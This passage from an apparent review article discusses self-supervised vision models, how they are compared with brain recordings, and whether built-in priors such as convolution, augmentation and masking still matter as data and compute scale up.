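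All four variants learned which things occur together, but only those that received the saccade also learned the layout. Given a baseball player's upper body and a downward saccade, the full variant predicted features closest to those of a glimpse of feet and ground. It could also retrieve what it had seen at an earlier location, even when the locations held glimpses from unrelated scenes, so it had learned more than typical layouts.

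The brain comparison used fMRI recordings of eight people viewing 515 scenes, none of which appeared in the networks' training. Representational similarity analysis first measures how different the responses to each pair of scenes are, both in a brain area and in a network layer. It then measures how much of the variation in the brain's differences the network's differences explain. The table gives this share for the ventral visual cortex, using each network's best layer and glimpse.

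| Pretrained encoder | Glimpse only | With saccade | With memory | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, SimCLR | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet labels | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| DINOv2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The best variant, with a memory and the SimCLR encoder, beat every other network in the comparison. EfficientNet-B3, trained on ImageNet labels, came closest with 0.19. SigLIP 2, trained on pictures with captions, reached 0.17, and the best version of DINOv2 reached 0.15. The same recurrent architecture, trained on the same scenes and glimpses, reached 0.16 when it predicted a language model's representation of the scene's caption and 0.14 when it named the objects. These controls show that the architecture and the COCO photographs do not account for the gain.

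Memory improved the networks' match to the brain with nearly every encoder. Saccade information improved their predictions but usually lowered that match. Without memory, it lowered the match for ten of the eleven encoders that Thorat and colleagues tried, and with memory its effect varied by encoder. They suggest that a network without saccade information can learn only which things belong in the same scene, and that this may suit recordings of people who kept their eyes on the centre of the picture.

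The glimpse-only variant complicates the case for predicting change. It cannot infer where the eye is going, yet it reached 0.22, almost as high as the best score. Its task is close to pairing two moments of the same scene, as slowness does, and most of the improved match seems to come from that.

The match also depended on where the glimpses came from. Training on glimpses from random places raised it by 0.04 over the raw glimpse features. Keeping the glimpses near the centre, as people do, added 0.031. Choosing places to suit each scene added 0.043, and putting the glimpses in a human-like order added 0.013. Gaze therefore contributed more here than in most of Schaumlöffel and colleagues' recognition tests.

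The networks also rely heavily on earlier training. Their best encoder learned from ImageNet with SimCLR's ordinary crops and colour distortions, and the researchers kept it frozen. When they trained the encoder on glimpses instead, they got no meaningful match to the brain, which they attribute to COCO's limited variety. No variant using the other two encoders in the table matched EfficientNet-B3. So the study shows that predicting glimpses can build a good scene representation from good object features, but not that it can produce those features. Even the best models explain less than half of the variance that the participants share.

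### What a match to the brain is worth

Both kinds of brain comparison measure how closely a network resembles neural recordings, not how well it performs visual tasks. In Yerxa and colleagues' study, the match to IT rose while recognition performance stayed flat or fell. In Thorat and colleagues' study, saccade information improved the network's predictions but usually lowered its match to the recordings.

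Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that for several years networks predicted IT responses better as their ImageNet accuracy rose, but that beyond about 70% accuracy, more accurate networks predicted IT worse. In a second set of IT recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on one version of ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. They argue that the newer networks recognise objects by features that people don't use, such as watermarks and backgrounds. In support, they report that training networks to rely on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important improved the match to IT.

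Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. More training images and more computation improved the match at first, but it then levelled off for every kind of recording, whereas Linsley and colleagues found a decline. The results may differ because Gokce and colleagues' main set of networks varied in scale under controlled conditions, while Linsley and colleagues used networks that engineers had built in many different ways. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) also reports a plateau for neural recordings, but finds that larger networks kept becoming more like people in their behaviour, so matching neurons and matching human choices are also separate achievements.

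Gokce and colleagues also found that the score depends heavily on how many recordings researchers use to fit the weighted sums. Adding recordings raised the score more than any change to the networks did, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

Very different networks also tie when ranked by brain match. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. For most brain areas, several networks with different architectures, training data and objectives were statistically as good as the best one. When the researchers scored the networks by weighted sums, the top ones predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so the scores could hardly distinguish them.

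They therefore added a stricter test. Each visual area resembles some other areas more than others, and this profile is very similar from person to person. A network layer that really corresponds to an area should have the same profile, but many of the top-ranked networks failed this test. Höfling and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a network to predict recordings, but not for claiming that it computes what the brain computes.

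Neither kind of score directly tests equivariance, which concerns how a representation changes. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) proposes a test that does. For a given change between two pictures, such as from a lifeless object to an animal, it estimates the corresponding changes in brain activity and in a network's representation. It then maps the brain's change into the network's representation space and measures its distance from the network's change. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means chance.

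Kamitani first tried this on an artificial world with five properties: horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and colour. The simulated brain represented all five. One simulated network kept only the positions, and another kept only size, angle and colour. A standard measure of similarity gave both networks 0.99. The new test gave each network about 0.02 for the properties it kept and about 0.57 for those it lost, so the test identified the missing properties.

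On fMRI recordings from five people and three image-recognition networks, the change between animate and inanimate things agreed best, with a score of 0.39 (lower is better), compared with 0.52 for the next best property. Changes in simple visual properties agreed mainly between early visual areas and early layers. The sample is small, and the result depends on a third network that defines what counts as a change. Yerxa and colleagues' networks would be a natural case for this test, because they are claimed to change as IT does, and Brain-Score measures only how well they predict IT's responses to separate images.

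## Fewer built-in assumptions: what happens when data are plentiful

Most of the methods described so far add an assumption to training, and most experiments testing them used ImageNet or smaller datasets. Many AI researchers expect such assumptions to help only while data and computing power are scarce, and to limit networks' performance once both are plentiful.

The best-known statement of this view is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In his account of 70 years of AI research, people keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and eventually a general method that can use far more computing power overtakes these programs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern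 appeared in Go 20 years later. Sutton argues that this happens because computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a method designed for today's computing power soon competes with methods that use much more. He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning, and leave out their own ideas about space, objects and symmetry.

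The essay's account of vision is less radical than this conclusion. Sutton writes that modern networks have dropped hand-designed edge detectors and "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution and invariance are themselves priors, and researchers had tried to remove both within five years.

### Removing convolution

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model replaces convolution with layers that let any patch of a picture exchange information with any other, from the first layer on. It still applies the same weights to every patch, but it has to learn which patches are neighbours.

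"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" compared transformers and ResNets trained on three labelled datasets: ImageNet (1.3 million pictures), ImageNet-21k (14 million) and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million. The ResNets did better when trained on ImageNet, and the transformers did better when trained on the larger datasets. In a more controlled test on subsets of JFT-300M, a small transformer was much worse than a ResNet50 of similar computing cost after training on 9 million pictures, but better after 90 million or more. The largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same 303 million pictures, and took about a quarter of the computing time to train. The paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

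They also looked inside a trained transformer and found that it had given neighbouring patches similar position codes, which reflected the rows and columns of the picture. Some of its early attention was highly local, much like a convolution's. So the network had learned from data part of what convolution assumes. This is probably the best argument for the bitter lesson in vision: if an assumption is true of images, a network will learn it from enough images, and building it in only saves data.

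### What later work corrected

The 2020 paper reported that transformers generalise poorly without very large datasets, but this depended on how they were trained. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the same architecture on ImageNet alone, in less than three days on one computer, and reached 83.1% accuracy. They changed the training recipe, including the use of augmentation.

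Touvron and colleagues improved the transformer's accuracy by training it to match the answers of another network, the teacher, as well as the labels. The student reached 82.7% with a convolutional teacher that was 81.7% accurate, but only 81.9% with a transformer teacher that was 81.8% accurate. They think the student probably inherited some of convolution's assumptions through the teacher's answers. Their best version reached 85.2%, above the 84.15% that a transformer of the same size had reached after pretraining on 303 million pictures.

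In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found that augmentation and regularisation, combined with more computation, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training data. Transformers that they trained on 14 million public images matched or beat counterparts trained on JFT-300M. Priors and data can therefore substitute for each other, and the prior removed from the architecture had partly moved into the augmentation.

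Convolution also does not seem to hurt performance at scale. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that a modernised convolutional network matched or outperformed transformers of similar size after pretraining on a large dataset. The results below come from networks pretrained on even more labelled pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Network | Design | Pretraining pictures | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
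|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 90.45 |
| CoAtNet-7 | Hybrid of convolution and attention | 3 billion | 90.88 |
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution only | 4 billion | 90.4 |

The hybrid comes from *CoAtNet* (2021), which also describes a smaller version that matched the transformer with about two thirds of the computation. The purely convolutional network comes from *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), by Smith, Brock and colleagues. They attribute the belief that transformers scale better partly to comparisons with weak convolutional networks, usually the original 2015 ResNet. They say their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered most and the architecture hardly mattered.

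That supports only half of Sutton's claim. Convolution's advantage faded as data grew, but convolution never became a handicap, even with billions of images, probably because its assumptions are close to true for photographs. A prior should become a limit only where it is false, as the assumptions behind image augmentations often are.

### Removing the invariances

Data augmentation seemed harder to give up than convolution because SimCLR needs strong colour distortion to learn well. In earlier ImageNet tests, using only random crops reduced accuracy by 27.6 points for SimCLR and 13.1 points for BYOL. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) suspected that such losses came from the small scale of the experiments.

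They tested this on DINOv2, a student–teacher method that matches two large and eight small crops of each picture. A second loss hides some patches of a large crop from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's representation of them. The researchers compared four settings:

- Original: the program alters each crop separately, with random changes of colour, blur, flips and solarisation.
- Shared: the program draws one set of alterations per picture and applies it to all ten crops.
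- Crop and resize: the crops vary in position and zoom, with no other alteration.
- Crop: the crops vary only in position.

Augmentation normally trains a network to ignore changes such as tint and also gives it more varied pictures to train on. The Shared setting separates these effects. Suppose the program turns a photograph of a red car bluish. In the Original setting, the student may get a bluish crop and the teacher a greenish one, so the network has to ignore the tint to match them. In the Shared setting, both crops are bluish, so the network isn't penalized for recording the tint. The photograph may be yellowish the next time it comes up, so the network still trains on many more different pictures than the dataset contains.

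The researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe. The Shared setting scored 1.3 points below the Original after training on ImageNet, 1.0 below after training on the 14-million-picture version of ImageNet, and 0.4 below after training on 142 million pictures. They conclude that augmentation helps mainly by increasing the amount of data and that the invariance itself is secondary. A model trained on the 14 million pictures with crops alone reached 84.0%. I-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of a picture and was the best earlier method without hand-crafted alterations, reached 79.3%.

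Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They repeated the training on the 142 million pictures, but without the hidden-patch loss. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

| Setting | With hidden patches | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5 | 82.6 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 82.1 |

Without hidden patches, the Shared setting's deficit is 1.4 points, as large as it was on ImageNet. Invariance therefore seems to be dispensable at scale partly because predicting hidden patches has some of the same effect. The Shared setting also does no better than plain resized crops, so the whole benefit of the alterations on this test came from invariance. But on a dataset of plant and animal species, the Shared setting beat resized crops by 2.8 points, which fits the view that variety matters.

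The Shared network showed some invariance too, although its training did not require it. Moutakanni and colleagues compared each network's representations of 16 altered copies of the same picture. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 for the Original setting, 0.64 for Shared and 0.56 for Crop.

Removing the augmentations helped where they suited the data badly. On two sets of aerial images and four of chest X-rays, none of which the network had trained on, crops alone beat the Original setting in five of the six cases, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Crops alone gained 4.8 points on traffic signs but lost 3.2 on company logos.

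### Scale of the network and choice of settings

"Scale" in these arguments covers data, computation and network size, which do not all affect the value of priors in the same way. As Moutakanni and colleagues enlarged the network, the best setting without colour alterations fell further behind the Original, from 0.6 points for the two smallest networks to 1.5 points for the largest. They explain that a bigger network overfits more easily and needs more data, which augmentation supplies. So priors lose value when data grow faster than the network, but can gain value in the reverse case.

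The choice of training settings can reverse the conclusion. The researchers had two sets of settings (learning rate, weight decay and so on), one tuned for long training on large datasets and the other for short training on ImageNet. With the first set, the network trained on ImageNet with resized crops reached 49.6%, 29.1 points below the Original setting and about as low as the earlier result for SimCLR. With the second set, it reached 78.7%. Changing only the learning rate raised the result to 74.2%, recovering most of the difference.

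A researcher who had tried only the first set would have concluded that augmentation is necessary on small datasets. The same problem may affect many comparisons of priors, because engineers usually tune a recipe with its standard augmentations and then remove one. Comparisons can also overstate the benefit of a new prior if researchers tune the new method more carefully than the baseline.

Longer training on ImageNet, the small dataset, made the networks without augmentation worse, probably through overfitting. On the larger datasets, their gap to the Original setting narrowed.

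### Temporal Difference in Vision

Daithankar, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions*, went further and removed crops and masks too. They argue that any invariance forces a network to discard something that some task will need, and that this cost matters more as data grow. Their method, Temporal Difference in Vision, uses two video frames a quarter of a second apart:

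1. A frame encoder turns the current frame into a representation.
2. A motion encoder receives the difference between the two frames, pixel by pixel, together with the current representation, and outputs a change.
3. The program adds the change to the current representation. The sum is the prediction for the next frame.
4. A slowly updated teacher copy of the frame encoder computes the target from the real next frame.

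In the earlier example, where a cup's code changed from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.5), the motion encoder would supply the change, (0, 0.3).

Two losses train the system. The first is the squared distance between prediction and target. The second guards against collapse by converting the prediction and target into scores over many learned prototypes and training the two sets of scores to agree. The program subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores so that no single prototype can rank first for every frame. Without the first loss, or without the motion encoder, training collapsed.

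The system receives the current frame and the pixel difference, which add up to exactly the next frame, so it does not have to forecast the future. Daithankar and colleagues therefore describe the method poorly when they say it assumes only causality, the principle that the immediate future is predictable from the past. Its assumption is closer to the idea that Yerxa and colleagues tested, in which a change in the picture corresponds to a vector added to the representation.

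### Taking priors out of DINO

The researchers removed priors from DINO one after another to show how much existing methods depend on them. Each row of the table includes the removals above it, and the score is accuracy at classifying ImageNet images.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINO with all crops and alterations | 24.63 |
| Without colour changes and other alterations | 16.44 |
| Without small crops | 13.64 |
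| Without random cropping of one large view | 8.04 |
| Without random cropping of the other | 0.84 (collapse) |
| Temporal Difference in Vision | 8.79 |

After the last removal step, the student and teacher see the same image, so the student learns nothing from matching the teacher. The resulting collapse shows that the two views must differ, but it is little evidence about whether cropping is the right way to make them differ. Temporal Difference in Vision uses differences over time instead and performs about as well as DINO with a single random crop. It learns something useful with few built-in assumptions, but achieves about a third of the full recipe's performance.

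The method did better on tasks that depend on motion and layout. The researchers trained all the networks on Something-Something V2, about 220,000 short clips of hands handling objects, and then fine-tuned them to estimate optical flow, or how far each pixel moves between two frames. The smaller version had an average error of 9.84 pixels on the clean test images, against 11.31 for iBOT (DINO with hidden patches) and 13.03 for DINO. The method beat both in three of the four combinations of network size and test version. It also made fewer large errors in judging depth from two cameras, though its average error was higher.

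The new method was slightly worse than DINO at segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with a category. Its smaller version scored 10.54 on ADE20K, a set of varied scenes, and 37.54 on street scenes, against DINO's 10.71 and 39.85. All the ADE20K scores are low, since the crops-only DINOv2 network of Moutakanni and colleagues scored 43.5 on the same dataset with only a linear readout. The comparison is therefore with well-known recipes trained on a small amount of unusual video, far below the scale at which weak assumptions are supposed to win.

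Training on more video did not improve the results. FineVideo, which has about twice as much usable footage, gave a top-five accuracy of 10.75% after the same number of training steps, compared with 17.05% for the original clips. Three times as much training raised it to 16.04%. Mixing datasets made the results worse, and the camera movements in Ego4D made the pixel differences too noisy. Daithankar and colleagues blame the quality of the video and settings they had tuned for the smaller dataset, which is plausible given what Moutakanni and colleagues found about tuning. Still, the argument for the method is that it should gain more from scale than its rivals, and it has so far shown no such gain.

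### Whether masking measures the strength of an assumption

The paper's direct evidence that the need for priors shrinks with more data comes from a separate experiment that does not use the new method. The researchers trained DINO on 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet, hiding patches that covered 10%, 30% or 50% of each image. They treat the hidden share as the strength of the prior, because the network must represent a partly hidden image like the whole one, and hiding more forces it to treat more detail as irrelevant.

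With 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,300 pictures, hiding 30% scored more than 12 points below hiding 50%. With all of ImageNet, hiding 30% scored higher than hiding 50%, so the best share to hide fell from 50% to 30% as data grew. Hiding 10%, the weakest assumption, also narrowed the gap with more data but remained behind 50% throughout.

The share of an image that a mask hides is a poor measure of the assumptions it builds into training. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained I-JEPA on 100 ImageNet categories with masks that hid the same area in different shapes. Accuracy was 40.8% with scattered patches, 40.3% with thin horizontal strips and 64.3% with four large blocks. A network can fill in scattered patches or strips by blending their surroundings, without representing objects, but large blocks hide structure that blending cannot recover.

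A heavier mask also makes the task harder and gives the network more distinct versions of each picture. Both effects could matter most with only 1,300 pictures, just as the Shared setting helped by multiplying a small dataset. On this reading, the experiment shows that small datasets need more augmentation, which is true but weaker than the claim that assumptions become bottlenecks. The networks also kept random resized crops throughout to prevent collapse, and the largest dataset had 1.3 million pictures.

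### What counts as a prior

Cropping is a prior because it assumes that two parts of a picture belong together, which fails for a picture of a cluttered room. The crops-only setting of Moutakanni and colleagues therefore still relies on a strong assumption about images, although this assumption transfers to other kinds of data more easily than the one behind colour jitter.

A teacher network encodes no assumptions about vision, but it still counts as an inductive bias because it steers training away from collapsed solutions. The same is true of the prototypes in *Temporal Difference in Vision*. The paper lists clustering images into prototypes among the biases it avoids, yet its second loss does something very similar.

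Continuity over time is also a prior. It fails at every cut in an edited film, so the researchers had to split FineVideo into pieces. When they gave the motion encoder the whole frame instead of the pixel difference, training collapsed. They attribute this to the whole frame lacking a strong bias towards encoding change, which implies that the pixel difference supplies one.

Predicting the next frame never requires a network to discard an object's colour or position, whereas training on altered copies does. But prediction still allows the network to discard them, and the robot world models that dropped the moving parts of a scene also had a predictive objective.

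### The claim that abler species hardcode less

Daithankar and colleagues also argue that insects rely heavily on innate behaviour, mammals learn much more, and humans learn the most. They infer that evolution has arrived at the weakest priors that still let an animal learn enough within its lifetime to survive.

The pattern fits their main claim in one respect, because an animal with a short life has little experience to learn from and should need more built in. But innate behaviour is different from a prior for learning. In the simulations of evolution described earlier, competence at birth and speed of learning could evolve separately. A species with little innate behaviour could still have strong built-in assumptions about how to learn.

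Human experience is also small by the standards of machine learning. At the rate Cusack and colleagues suggest, 3,600 objects a day, a baby sees about 1.3 million in a year, the size of ImageNet. At that scale, augmentation still matters a good deal and convolutional networks outperform a plainly trained transformer. If the value of priors depends on the amount of data, human infants have little enough data to benefit from strong ones.

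### What the strongest encoders still build in

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights, six times as many as the largest DINOv2. DINOv3 keeps DINOv2's student and teacher, two large and eight small crops, hidden patches, and a loss term that spreads representations out. The public recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet also keeps colour jitter, conversion to grey, blur, solarisation and flips, according to *Growing to See* (2026). Four of the five researchers who had shown in 2024 that these alterations were optional also co-wrote *DINOv3*. The alterations need little computation and improved results by up to a point in the 2024 tests, so there was little reason to drop them.

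The choice of images is another built-in judgement. The team started with about 17 billion images from Instagram and used an earlier network to select 1.689 billion that covered the range of visual content evenly. They added images resembling those in chosen datasets, and the public datasets themselves. In a shorter test run, this mixture reached 87.2% on ImageNet, against 84.8% for unselected images. The difference was much larger for identifying species, 87.0% against 70.1%.

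Increasing scale also created a problem that further increases did not solve. The network kept getting better at classifying whole pictures, but after about 200,000 training steps it got worse at segmentation. Its representations of individual patches had started to resemble those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the picture. The remedy, Gram anchoring, computes the similarity between every pair of patches in a picture and pushes these similarities towards those from an earlier version of the network. The patch representations can still change as long as their similarities stay the same. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps. The largest network therefore needed an extra constraint, but this came from an earlier version of itself rather than from knowledge about vision.

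Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of video. The network predicts the representation of large hidden blocks of a clip from the visible remainder, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder provides the target. Its position codes have separate parts for time, height and width. Xie and Alanwar's tests on a small network of this type suggest why hiding large blocks matters. Hiding whole frames gave the worst results, because the network could recover them from the frames before and after. Other methods use the fact that video changes slowly as their training signal, but here it gives the network a shortcut.

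Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million clips and images raised V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six tasks by 1.0 point, and tripling the size of the network added another 1.5. In a separate test, filtering a large YouTube collection to resemble four smaller datasets raised accuracy by 1.4 points over using it unfiltered, about as much as the gain from eleven times more data. Three of those four datasets also appeared in the training video or the six test tasks, so part of this gain may reflect similarity to the tests.

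Neither recipe uses gaze or a fixed first layer modelled on V1. V-JEPA 2 trains first on short, low-resolution clips and moves to longer, sharper ones at the end. This resembles an infant's visual development, but its purpose is to save computation. V-JEPA 2.1, a successor cited in *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026), is designed to improve patch-level features, as is Gram anchoring.

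Researchers who adapt these encoders to narrower fields often put assumptions back. *HERO* (2026) applies the DINOv3 recipe to microscope images of tissue and removes colour changes only from the images that the anchoring network receives, to get a cleaner target. *Mask What Matters* (2026) adapts V-JEPA to driving video with a version of the gaze prior, using saliency maps to keep the relevant parts of the road scene visible and hide the less informative parts more often.
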